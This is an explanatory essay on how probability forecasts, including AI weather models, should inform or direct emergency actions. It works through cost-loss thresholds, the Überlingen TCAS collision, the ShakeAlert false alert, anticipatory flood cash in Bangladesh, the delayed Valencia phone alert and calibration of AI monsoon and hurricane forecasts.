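# Algorithmic forecasts in emergency decisions: when they should inform or direct action, and how to test and audit them

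## What does a probability forecast tell someone who must act in an emergency?

A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen in a defined place and period, such as a 30% chance that a river will top its levee at one town before noon on Friday. Flood agencies, storm forecasters, volcano observatories, ambulance dispatchers and search-and-rescue teams all use these forecasts, and software increasingly produces them. Some of this software solves physical equations for the atmosphere or a river, and some, which is what people usually mean by AI, has learned patterns from past records.

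Whoever receives a probability forecast must turn it into a decision, such as whether to order an evacuation. Many decisions based on weather forecasts are yes-or-no choices, often with a threshold for action, according to the National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006). A simple theory for setting that threshold requires a probability and a set of losses, but the forecast supplies only the probability.

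### What the percentage means

Weather services get many of their probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts made by running one numerical model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. The share of runs in which the event occurs is a first estimate of its probability. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from the English county of Devon. In the forecast for midnight at the start of 28 October 2013, only 5 of 51 runs put the rainfall total above 30 mm, the highest of four categories, but more than 30 mm fell.

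Was a forecast of about 10% wrong, then? One wet night cannot settle it, because events with a 10% chance do happen. The test is to collect all the occasions on which the forecast stood at 10% and count how often the event followed. If it followed about one time in ten, and the same agreement holds at 30% and 70%, the forecast has good calibration. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* contains a check of this sort for the Atlantic and Pacific storm outlooks of the United States. It plots the probabilities that the centre gave for a tropical cyclone forming within two or seven days against the frequency with which cyclones formed, and it shows how many forecasts lie behind each point. (A frequency that rests on six cases means little.)

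The share of ensemble members that predict an event is often an unreliable estimate of its probability. Economou and colleagues fitted a statistical correction to one winter of forecasts and observations for Devon, then tested it on 278 forecasts from the next winter. The uncorrected shares were unreliable, and warnings based on them led to higher losses than warnings based on the corrected ones.

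Calibration also differs from accuracy as the news usually reports it. In *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), the Florida broadcaster Local 10 reported that Google DeepMind's AI model beat the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in a preliminary tally by James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the centre. Track error measures how far a storm ended up from its predicted position. A model can have small track errors and still give probabilities that are too high or too low. A perfectly calibrated forecast can also be almost useless. Someone who gives the long-run average every day will match the observed frequency but never distinguish dangerous days from safe ones.

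### How evidence moves a probability

That long-run average has a use all the same, as a starting point. In the Devon data for the winter of 2012–13, 5% of the readings fell in the highest category, so 5% would serve as the prior, the probability of very heavy rain before anyone has looked at the day's evidence. The probability after the evidence is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

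posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not.

Suppose a riverside town has a 2% prior chance of a damaging flood over the next day. An upstream gauge then gives a reading that is four times as likely before a flood as on a day without one. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying them by 4 gives posterior odds of 0.0816, which is a probability of about 7.5% (0.0816 divided by 1.0816).

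Counting days gives the same result. Suppose the reading appears before 80% of floods (the hit rate) and on 20% of days without a flood (the false alarm rate), which makes the ratio 4. In 1,000 such days there are 20 floods, and the reading precedes 16 of them. It also appears on 196 of the 980 days without a flood. So 16 of the 212 days with the reading, or 7.5%, bring a flood.

Software usually does this arithmetic and displays only the posterior. But someone chose the prior, and a different choice could change what the town should do.

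### When acting beats waiting

Suppose that evacuating the town costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $40 million if the flood came. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | $2 million | $2 million |
| Stay | $40 million | nothing |

Write C for the cost of protection, L for the loss it would prevent and P for the probability of the flood. Evacuating costs C whatever the river does. Staying costs L if the flood comes and nothing otherwise, which averages out at P × L. Staying is therefore the more expensive choice on average whenever P × L is greater than C, or

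P > C/L

C/L is called the cost-loss ratio, and in this simple model it is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than waiting. For the town it is 2/40, or 5%. At the prior of 2%, staying costs $0.8 million on average, less than the $2 million for an evacuation, so the town should stay. At the posterior of 7.5%, staying costs $3 million on average, so the town should evacuate.

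By the same rule, any evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 2.6 would have justified leaving. That figure is the odds at the 5% threshold (0.0526) divided by the prior odds (0.0204). Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the same condition for a whole warning system. Compared with never acting, acting on the warnings lowers the average loss only if the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate exceeds that same figure of 2.6.

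Most people find it uncomfortable that the town should evacuate at 7.5%, when more than nine times in ten no flood comes. Over the 1,000 days above, evacuating on every such reading means 212 evacuations, 196 of them unnecessary, at a cost of $424 million. The four floods that arrive without the reading cost another $160 million. The total of $584 million is well below the $800 million that 20 floods would cost if the town never evacuated, and far below the $2 billion cost of evacuating every day. This many false alarms need not mean that the instrument is poor. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, advises designers to tell users that most alarms for an improbable event will be false, even from a very sensitive system.

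*Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) applies the cost-loss rule to evacuations around Vesuvius. It notes that a scientist may consider a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash) too low to justify calling an evacuation, even though a resident in its path may find that risk intolerable. By its figures, the threshold for evacuating is about 10%, still far short of scientific confidence that an eruption is coming.

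For earthquakes, the probabilities are lower still. The daily probability of a severe shock often stays under 1% even when the hazard is well above normal (Azarbakht and Douglas, 2022, *Decision support system for community earthquake drills*). If the town faced a 1% chance of its $40 million loss, the most it could sensibly spend on full protection would be $400,000. That rules out an evacuation but leaves room for cheaper steps, such as putting crews on alert.

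### What the forecast does not contain

The 7.5% probability does not account for the $2 million cost of an evacuation or for who pays it. Marzocchi and Woo observe that a false alarm is a modest nuisance to a visitor, who has a home and a job elsewhere, but a heavy burden for a resident, who may lose months of income. The agency that issues the warning also fears that a false alarm will damage its credibility. Economou and colleagues therefore draw up separate loss tables for the forecaster and the user. They compared warnings designed for a typical user with those from a tool at the Met Office, the British weather service, and found that the tool had issued fewer high-level warnings. They suggest that the tool may not suit people who are averse to risk. Whether either set of warnings is right depends on whose losses are counted.

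The forecast also does not show what anyone can do about the flood. The National Research Council illustrates this with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,500 people on the American Gulf Coast in 2005. Regional railways used the predicted path to get their trains out of New Orleans before landfall. An emergency manager with the same forecast also had to decide where to order an evacuation and arrange vehicles, National Guard troops, communications and money in less than 48 hours. The council thought that continuously updated evacuation times would have been very valuable. It added that uncertainty in the wind and rain forecasts was only part of the uncertainty over whether the levees would fail.

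Local people also have relevant knowledge. A road crew knows which bridge is shut, and a district nurse knows who cannot manage stairs. Much of this knowledge never reaches a database, but some of it enters formal systems. For example, Met Office forecasters judge the likely impact of a storm partly from experience of how vulnerable different parts of Britain are.

### Where the rule is too simple

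Some of the missing knowledge can go into C and L. The rule has other limits that better figures for the town would not remove.

It treats the choice as a single decision, now or never, whereas a real town can wait for the next bulletin. Marzocchi and Woo work out when waiting pays. If the threat fades, the delay has saved an unnecessary evacuation. If it grows, more people will still be inside when the hazard strikes. They conclude that the town should leave at once if

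extra share of people left behind by waiting > odds that the threat falls × C/L

where the odds compare the chance that the threat falls by the next bulletin with the chance that it rises. With even odds and the town's 5% ratio, a delay that would strand more than 5% of residents is too long. Where roads are clear, waiting may well be sensible even after the forecast has crossed the threshold. Around Naples, where traffic could lock solid, it usually would not be.

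The rule also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. Evacuations never do, and Marzocchi and Woo allow for 10% to 20% of people not getting out in time, including people who are frail, fear looters or doubt the scientists. If evacuating the example town prevented only $20 million of the $40 million loss, the threshold would rise to 10% and the 7.5% forecast would no longer justify evacuating.

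A harder assumption is that all losses can be measured on one scale. To divide C by L, somebody has to compare deaths with lost wages. For Vesuvius, Marzocchi and Woo based the value of a life on public policy. The authorities had offered families €30,000 to move away from the most dangerous zone. With 3.5 people to a family and roughly a 1% chance that a long-term resident would die in an eruption, the offer implied a willingness to pay about €860,000 to save a life, and they adopted €800,000 as a minimum. Three months of evacuation would cost about €8,000 a head, or 1% of that. They assumed that one evacuee in ten would owe their life to the order, so the threshold is 1% divided by 10%, which gives the 10% mentioned above. Doubling the value of a life would lower the threshold to 5% without any change in the science. They describe their parameters as illustrative, and say that Italy's civil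 protection authorities might revise many of them substantially.

Finally, the rule minimises the average loss, which can be low even if some months are ruinous. Stephenson simulated a month of daily warnings for an event with a one-in-thirty chance each day and a cost-loss ratio of 10%. The average loss was lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8% of the days without an event. The loss in an unusually bad month, which he measured with Value-at-Risk, a statistic banks use, was lowest when the false-alarm rate was 23%. A town that could not survive one missed flood therefore has a reason to act at a lower probability than C/L.

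### From a number on a screen to an automatic action

With a threshold in hand, it becomes possible to let the forecast do more than inform. In advisory use the forecast is one input, and a person chooses the action. In prescriptive use the forecast fixes the action by a rule, either automatically or unless a person overrides it. These are the two ends of a scale, and engineers have long divided it more finely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out ten levels of automation in an influential paper of 2000, and the FAA chapter prints a ladder of the same kind. At level 1 the system gives no help with the choice. It then offers a full set of options (2), narrows them to a few (3), suggests one (4), acts if the person approves (5), or acts unless the person vetoes it in time (6). From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ only in how much it tells anyone afterwards. For emergency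 forecasts four steps are enough:

| Step | Levels | A familiar system |
|---|---|---|
| A probability shown | 1 | Hurricane outlook with a percentage chance that a storm will form |
| An action recommended | 2–5 | Met Office tool that proposes a warning colour to the forecaster |
| A default that a person can override | 6 | Smartwatch that detects a hard fall and calls for help unless the wearer cancels |
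| An automatic action | 7–10 | Railway system that brakes trains when sensors detect an earthquake |

The hurricane outlook is at level 1 because it doesn't help anyone choose an action, however much computing went into the percentage. For this reason, Parasuraman and his co-authors rated automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Storm forecasting is heavily automated in the first two stages, but people still choose the action. ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026) reported, after the season in which an AI model performed best, that forecasters treat the computer models as a guide.

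The Met Office tool also proposes a warning level, from green through yellow and amber to red. It sorts the ensemble's runs by severity, looks up each combination of likelihood and impact in a fixed table and picks the highest level it finds. A forecaster then weighs the proposal against other models and issues the warning.

The second and third steps differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The tool issues nothing if the forecaster ignores it, whereas the watch makes the call if its wearer lies still. On paper, this difference separates advisory use from prescriptive use. In practice, staff who accept every recommendation turn it into a default, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do so. A person can also carry out the action in prescriptive use. For example, a flood plan is prescriptive if it obliges the duty officer to order an evacuation once the forecast reaches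 5%. That 5% is a trigger, meaning a forecast value agreed in advance at which a stated action starts.

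## When should a forecast be allowed to direct the action?

A flood plan with a fixed trigger moves the decision from the duty officer to whoever wrote the plan. The officer may know things that the planners did not, so this needs a justification. Defenders of such rules usually rely on some mix of five conditions: there is too little time to deliberate; engineers have tested the rule on enough past or simulated cases to know how it behaves; the people responsible have agreed in advance what losses they will accept; the action is cheap or reversible, so a false alarm does little harm; and several parties have to act alike. In that last case, a mediocre rule that everyone follows can work better than good judgement that each party exercises alone.

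Aircraft collision avoidance systems come closer than most emergency systems to meeting all five conditions. Their best-known failure happened when only one of two crews followed the rule.

### The instruction a pilot must follow

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft by interrogating their transponders. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its two kinds of message. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") highlights the other aircraft on a display so that pilots can look for it and get ready. A resolution advisory orders a vertical manoeuvre, such as "Climb, climb", and marks the acceptable rates of climb or descent on an instrument. Only the traffic advisory is advisory use in the sense of the previous section. Pilots must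 now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

TCAS chooses the manoeuvre by extending both flight paths in a straight line. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends, and each crew's safety therefore depends on what the other does. If both units pick the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse.

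On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. German air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
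| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew complies | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew has begun to descend |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller misses | |
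| 21:35:24 | | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the descent continues |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. He had some grounds for this, because the aircraft's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided in almost identical circumstances.

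BFU found that the controller gave his instruction too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would very probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

The controller could not have known this, because the equipment did not send its instructions to the ground. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew to look for the Boeing on the wrong side. Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller says. In a passage quoted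 by FlightGlobal, the investigators reasoned that the only procedure the system's design allows after a resolution advisory is to follow it.

TCAS was also at fault, because its logic did not detect that the Tupolev's crew was not following its instruction. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that reversing the Boeing's instruction from descend to climb would have prevented the collision. The designers had assumed that pilots follow TCAS instructions, but radar records show that pilots often behave differently.

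### How ACAS X turns probabilities into instructions

ACAS X, the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, starts from a probabilistic model of what aircraft and pilots will do. The engineers do most of the work before any flight:

1. They divide the possible encounters into as many as 10 million states. Each state is a combination of the aircraft's positions and speeds.
2. For each state and each possible instruction, including silence, a statistical model gives the probability of every state that could come next. It allows for pilots who respond quickly, slowly or late.
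3. They assign costs. A near mid-air collision has a very large cost and an instruction a small one, with extra costs for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb or descent.
4. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known. One step earlier, it calculates the expected cost of each instruction, keeps the cheapest and records it in a table. It then moves back another step and repeats the calculation.

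The sum in the fourth step is

expected cost = cost of the instruction + total of (probability of each next state × cost of that state)

The method, dynamic programming, takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X reads its sensors once a second, works out how probable each state is, and looks up the best instruction in the table.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a near collision costs 10,000 and an instruction costs 10. If the chance of a near collision is 0.3% when the system stays silent and 0.1% when it orders a climb, silence has an expected cost of 30. The climb has an expected cost of 20 (10 for the instruction and 10 for the remaining risk), so the system orders it. If the risk with silence is only 0.15%, the expected cost of silence falls to 15, below the climb's 20, and the system stays silent. Under the cost-loss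 rule, an instruction is worthwhile here when it cuts the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Unlike that simple rule, the backward calculation also includes waiting as an option. Using a simplified model of two aircraft flying level at nearly the same height, Kochenderfer and colleagues show that waiting is sometimes best, because it will soon be clearer which aircraft will end up above the other, and an early instruction might need reversing. Many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years found this surprising. In the same model, the table has no instructions for the last five seconds before a collision because pilots are assumed to take exactly five seconds to respond. When the model allows for pilots who respond faster, the table has instructions for those seconds too.

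Real collisions are too rare to provide a test of such a table. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transport at about one per 100 million flight hours. Engineers therefore simulate encounters, using models fitted to recorded flights. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe one that draws on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites. For ACAS X, the developers also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had raised an alert, and added others designed to be difficult.

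In the 2012 results, ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. It left 4.8% of the collision risk that aircraft would face with no system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS, a reduction of about 47% (the article also gives 54% in one place). But on approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X issued 10,363 alerts, compared with 7,580 for TCAS, because the engineers had not included those approaches in the model behind the table. Even a very large test can miss situations that the designers left out of the model, and the developers caught this problem only because they had tested parallel approaches separately.

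A team of experts also chose the costs, over six rounds of setting targets, running simulations, reviewing awkward encounters one by one and adjusting the logic. They could do this calmly, years before any crew depended on the answer. Directing the crew is also easier to justify because a climb of a few hundred feet disrupts a flight very little, and the crew can undo it once the danger has passed.

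### Braking trains before the shaking arrives

An earthquake early warning is a forecast of shaking from an earthquake that has already begun. The fastest waves, called P waves, travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second and do little damage. The S waves, which shake the ground harder, travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Seismometers near the source detect the P waves, software estimates the earthquake's size and location, and a radio or cable signal overtakes both kinds of wave. On Japan's high-speed railway, the Shinkansen, the signal cuts power to the line, which triggers the trains' emergency brakes without a dispatcher's involvement.

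A rough calculation shows how much a dispatcher's delay matters. Suppose a train is running at 300 km/h, 100 kilometres from the source, and the signal arrives five seconds after the earthquake starts. The S waves take about 29 seconds to reach the train, so it has 24 seconds to brake. If it slows by one metre per second every second, it will be down to about 215 km/h when the shaking starts, with roughly half its original kinetic energy. If a dispatcher first took ten seconds to read the message and decide, the train would still be going about 250 km/h, with 70% of its energy.

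Real warnings can be slower than that. In December 2024 an earthquake of magnitude 5.7 struck 63 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada. The first message from ShakeAlert, the early warning system for the American West Coast, had the magnitude exactly right but came 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began (ShakeAlert, 2024). By then the S waves would have travelled about 57 kilometres, so the city had perhaps two seconds of warning before they arrived.

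A false stop delays passengers, requires a check of the track and may cause some standing passengers to fall. Suppose it holds 30 trains with 800 people each for 20 minutes. Passengers would lose 8,000 hours, worth $200,000 at $25 an hour. If braking before a real earthquake would on average prevent $100 million of deaths, injuries and damage, the action threshold is 0.2%, and the railway should tolerate up to 499 false stops for every justified one. These figures are invented, but the threshold would still be low with much less favourable ones.

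On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The first message was logged at 16:07 UTC, just after 8 a.m. local time (ShakeAlert, 2025). USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary account from the US Geological Survey, which operates the system, attributes the warning to software that misread signals from five seismometers. Three sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against false alerts were insufficient to stop the warning.

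Signals from five stations would be strong evidence of an earthquake if the stations' errors were independent. If one station's signal is 100 times as likely in an earthquake as without one, two independent stations give a likelihood ratio of 10,000 and three give a million. But three stations that share a faulty communications link may provide hardly more evidence than one. Waiting for signals from stations farther away would help to expose such a fault, but it would also use up time people need to act on the warning. The USGS is changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping the requirement for very fast detection.

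The alert went to phones through the federal emergency system, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems. Kevin Mullin, a Californian congressman, complained in a letter that it had reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, and had confused emergency managers (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). A railway that brakes on such a message would have lost some minutes. A gas company that automatically cut off a city's supply might have needed weeks to visit every home and relight the boilers. The same message can therefore justify an automatic action for one user and not for another, depending on how easily each can undo the action.

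### Money released before the water rises

Floods on large rivers give days of warning, so there is time to deliberate. But humanitarian agencies have begun to use forecast triggers even for these floods, because aid that depends on a decision after the disaster tends to arrive late. In this approach, called anticipatory action, agencies and their funders agree before the season who will receive money, for what purpose, and which forecast value will trigger payment.

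The United Nations tried this in 2020 on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh, with money from its Central Emergency Response Fund. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the two triggers. Preparations would start when a ten-day forecast gave more than a 50% chance of an extreme flow (one expected once in five years) lasting three days at a central gauge. The cash would go out when a five-day forecast predicted water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

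According to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the UN's relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June. The river forecast reached the first trigger eight days later, automatically releasing the funds to the agencies, and reached the second on 11 July. From 14 July, the World Food Programme sent 23,434 poor households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' spending on food. More than half received the money on the first day, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

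Pople and colleagues could not assign the money at random, so to measure its effect they compared paid households with unpaid households on the same lists. The programme had contracted a single mobile-money company, bKash, to save time, and households whose bKash account was inactive, or who used another company, received nothing. Three months later, children in the paid households were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and the adults surveyed reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a second survey of some of the households, recipients were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They had also been more likely to move relatives and livestock to safety.

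The two groups looked similar on most available characteristics, apart from a small difference in schooling. But Pople and colleagues had no data on income or wealth before the flood, so they cannot rule out hidden differences, and the figure for days without food depends on memory. A larger limitation is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot isolate the benefit of paying early, let alone the benefit of having a forecast rather than a committee release the money. *The importance of being early*, an earlier version by Pople, Hill and colleagues, claimed in its abstract that acting one day earlier near the peak improved welfare, but the 2026 abstract omits the claim. The best evidence for the trigger itself is the comparison with 2019, which covers only two floods.

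People disagree about how rigid such triggers should be. Supporters of fixed triggers argue that agencies can prepare contracts and lists only if they know what will start the operation. A fixed value also makes it harder to lobby for the money or to stall, and outsiders can check afterwards whether the forecast reached it.

One argument for expert discretion is that a trigger can miss local differences in flooding. The trigger in Bangladesh used one gauge, but satellite images later showed that the flood peaked at quite different times in different villages. Such a rule will pay some households that stay dry and miss some that flood, which insurers call basis risk. The threshold also rests on little evidence. A flow expected once in five years occurs about six times in 30 years of records, whereas the designers of ACAS X could replay more than 100,000 aircraft encounters.

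I find neither side's pure version in the Bangladesh operation.

The forecast determined when the money was released, but staff chose the districts, checked the lists by phone and picked the payment company. About 14,600 of the 38,000 households they reached got no cash, largely because of the choice of payment company. One possible compromise is to let experts release money when the forecast is below the threshold, but never withhold it when the forecast is above. Local knowledge could then add to the response without slowing it, but it would also cause more false alarms. False alarms do fairly little harm here, since a poor family can use the cash even if the river stays low, although the fund cannot spend the same money again on the next flood.

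For storms, deciding when to act can be as hard as setting the threshold for action. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, consider relief supplies that have to travel from a distant hub. Supplies sent early may be stranded or destroyed if the storm turns, while supplies held back for a better forecast may arrive late. Their method picks storage sites for the most likely track, scores that plan against five possible landfalls, and then searches for the dispatch time that best balances the two risks. Their example is Typhoon Noru (2022). They take the forecast probabilities as given, so a badly calibrated forecast would produce a badly timed dispatch.

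### Ten and a half hours in Valencia

The strongest argument for letting a forecast direct the action is that people with discretion may wait too long. Supporters can now cite the flood of 29 October 2024 in the Spanish province of Valencia. The times of the weather warnings below come from *Informe sobre el episodio meteorológico de precipitaciones torrenciales y persistentes* (2024), a report by AEMET, the state weather agency. The times of the phone calls come from a chronology by MITECO (2024), the Spanish environment ministry.

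| Time on 29 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:31 and 07:36 | AEMET's Valencia office phones regional civil protection about the change to red on the southern coast |
| 07:36 | AEMET issues a red warning, its highest level, for the southern coast |
| 09:41 | AEMET issues red warnings for the northern coast and northern interior, for 90 mm of rain in an hour and 180 mm in twelve |
| 17:49 | AEMET extends the red warning on the northern coast to 20:00 |
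| 19:47 | AEMET extends it again, to 22:00, and raises the expected total to 200 mm |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends an alert to mobile phones across the province |

The phone alert came ten and a half hours after the red warnings of 09:41. Nuria Ruiz, the judge investigating the disaster, called it markedly late and wrong in its content in an order reported in La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025). The alert advised people to avoid travelling, but many victims died at home, in garages or in the street. She wrote that the deaths were avoidable, unlike the material damage. In a later order, covered by Crónica Económica, she counted 225 deaths in the case and rejected the idea that the storm had been unforeseen.

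Some of the delay may have come from waiting for permission. Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert* cites people present who said a technician testified that Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister responsible for emergencies, had ordered that nothing go out until she authorised it. *Court Files Show Valencia Drafted Es-Alert at 18:37*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that court files include a draft of the alert from 18:37, which would be 94 minutes before it was sent. Pradas is under investigation, and these findings and testimony come from a criminal inquiry, not a trial verdict. A parliamentary inquiry was also still hearing witnesses in June 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

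Officials in Valencia had hours to deliberate, so the usual defence of prescriptive use, lack of time, does not apply. The argument for it here is that a trigger agreed in a quiet month commits officials to act and removes the temptation to wait. Without one, waiting for one more bulletin always looks reasonable at the time, while an official who sends a needless alert to a whole province can expect complaints the next day.

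If the regional plan had required a phone alert for any zone under a red warning, the first message would have gone to the southern coast at 07:36, and the northern coast and northern interior would have had theirs at 09:41, hours before the deaths. The rule would have worked even though the rainfall forecast was far too low, because the forecast only had to cross the red-warning threshold, and it did. AEMET expected 150 to 180 mm in the worst places that day, but its station at Turís measured 772 mm, including 185 mm in a single hour.

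Deciding what the message should say is harder. A red warning for rain does not show which streets will flood. Paiporta and Catarroja, where many people died, lie on the plain below the hills where the heaviest rain fell, and the water reached them down a ravine. An automatic text written for heavy rain might well have given the same travel advice that the judge criticised. Telling people to leave basements and garages and move to an upper floor would have required either a second trigger, tied to the flow in the ravine, or a person who understood what was coming.

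That suggests dividing the task. A red warning could trigger a first alert automatically unless the duty officer cancels it within perhaps 15 minutes, so that hesitation would not delay it. Officials could still send more specific instructions and would decide on evacuations, which are costly and slow to reverse. Whether residents would still heed the first alert after several years depends on how many red warnings pass without a serious flood. One catastrophe cannot show this, so someone would have to count every red warning in the province and weigh the needless alerts against the floods in which an early message could have saved lives.

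## When should a forecast only inform the person who decides?

Under the arrangement suggested for Valencia, a trigger would send the first alert, but officials would still decide on evacuations. That assumes a person will sometimes choose better than a rule agreed in advance, and there are four main arguments for this. The person in charge may have information that the model lacks. The people affected may face such different losses that no single threshold suits them all. The event may be so rare that nobody can check whether a rule works. Finally, choosing whom to protect, and who will be worse off as a result, is a judgement about public values.

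### One message for people with different costs

The clearest formal result on how losses differ between people comes from farming, where decisions are slower than in an emergency. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) is about forecasts of when the monsoon rains will start in each part of India. A farmer who plants after a false start may lose the crop. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. No forecaster could have told each of them when to plant, because a farmer with irrigation or a relative in paid work can accept a risk that would ruin a neighbour without either.

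Their first proposition applies a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell. If the probabilities are calibrated, every user does at least as well on average with them as with a yes-or-no message made from them. This is because a user can work out the message from the probability, but not the reverse.

An invented example with floods shows the size of the effect. Over 100 days, a calibrated forecast gives a 5% chance of a flood on 60 days, 30% on 30 days and 80% on 10 days, so 20 floods are expected (3 + 9 + 8). A warehouse owner can move the stock upstairs for $10,000 and save $100,000, an action threshold of 10%. A factory owner has to stop production, which costs $50,000 and saves $100,000, a threshold of 50%. If both make the best use of what they receive, their average costs over the 100 days are:

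| What the owners receive | Warehouse | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| A warning when the chance is 50% or more | $1 million | $1.7 million |
| A warning when the chance is 10% or more | $700,000 | $2 million |
| The probability itself | $700,000 | $1.7 million |

With the stricter warning, floods still occur on 12 of the 90 days without a warning. That 13% chance is high enough that the warehouse owner does best to move the stock every day. The looser warning covers 40 days, and floods occur on 17 of them. Even at that 42.5% chance, the factory owner does best never to stop production. Only a forecast that gives the probability helps both owners decide when to act.

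Calibration matters because if floods came on only 5% of the days labelled 30%, the warehouse owner would spend $300,000 on those days to save $150,000 on average. Aitken and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in the raw output of NGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, and had to correct it.

Some people also adopt a forecast's figure in place of their own. The second proposition guarantees that they will not lose on average by doing so, but only if the forecast is calibrated and includes what they already know. For one region of India, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by 26 June, the chance is 42%. A farmer can see that the fields are dry, so a forecast based on the 9% would replace a good estimate with a bad one. Beyond one week ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably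 beat a baseline that included this observation, but a blend of two AI models with the baseline did. At one week, the blend's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, was about 15% lower than the baseline's over the years 2000 to 2024.

The result carries over only partly to emergencies, because the proofs assume that one farmer's decision does not affect another's harvest. That assumption is reasonable for choices such as moving stock upstairs or parking a car on higher ground, so people making them should have the percentage. It is much less so for an evacuation, where households that leave late share the road with everyone else who left late. The farmers also had weeks to think, and the forecasters had tested the wording in focus groups. For evacuations, the result is a reason to publish the probability alongside the order, so that a household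 with unusual needs can leave before its neighbours have to.

### What hurricane specialists still add

Hurricane forecasting provides some evidence on whether people have knowledge that a model lacks, because the US National Hurricane Center publishes its own errors beside those of its models. Every six hours, its specialists forecast each storm's position and strongest winds for up to five days ahead. They use physics-based models, statistical models and consensus aids, which combine several models and sometimes give more weight to those with a better record.

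The centre first used AI models in operations in the 2025 season, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that this began in late June, and that the centre included Google DeepMind's model in some of its consensus aids in 2026.

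In a paper published in *Nature* in August 2026, the company's researchers and their collaborators tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarises the result: on average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain of more than 24 hours for the storm's track, its intensity and the extent of its winds. Cangialosi is a co-author, so the hurricane centre took part in the research. The paper compared the model with other models, and only the centre's own verification compares it with the specialists.

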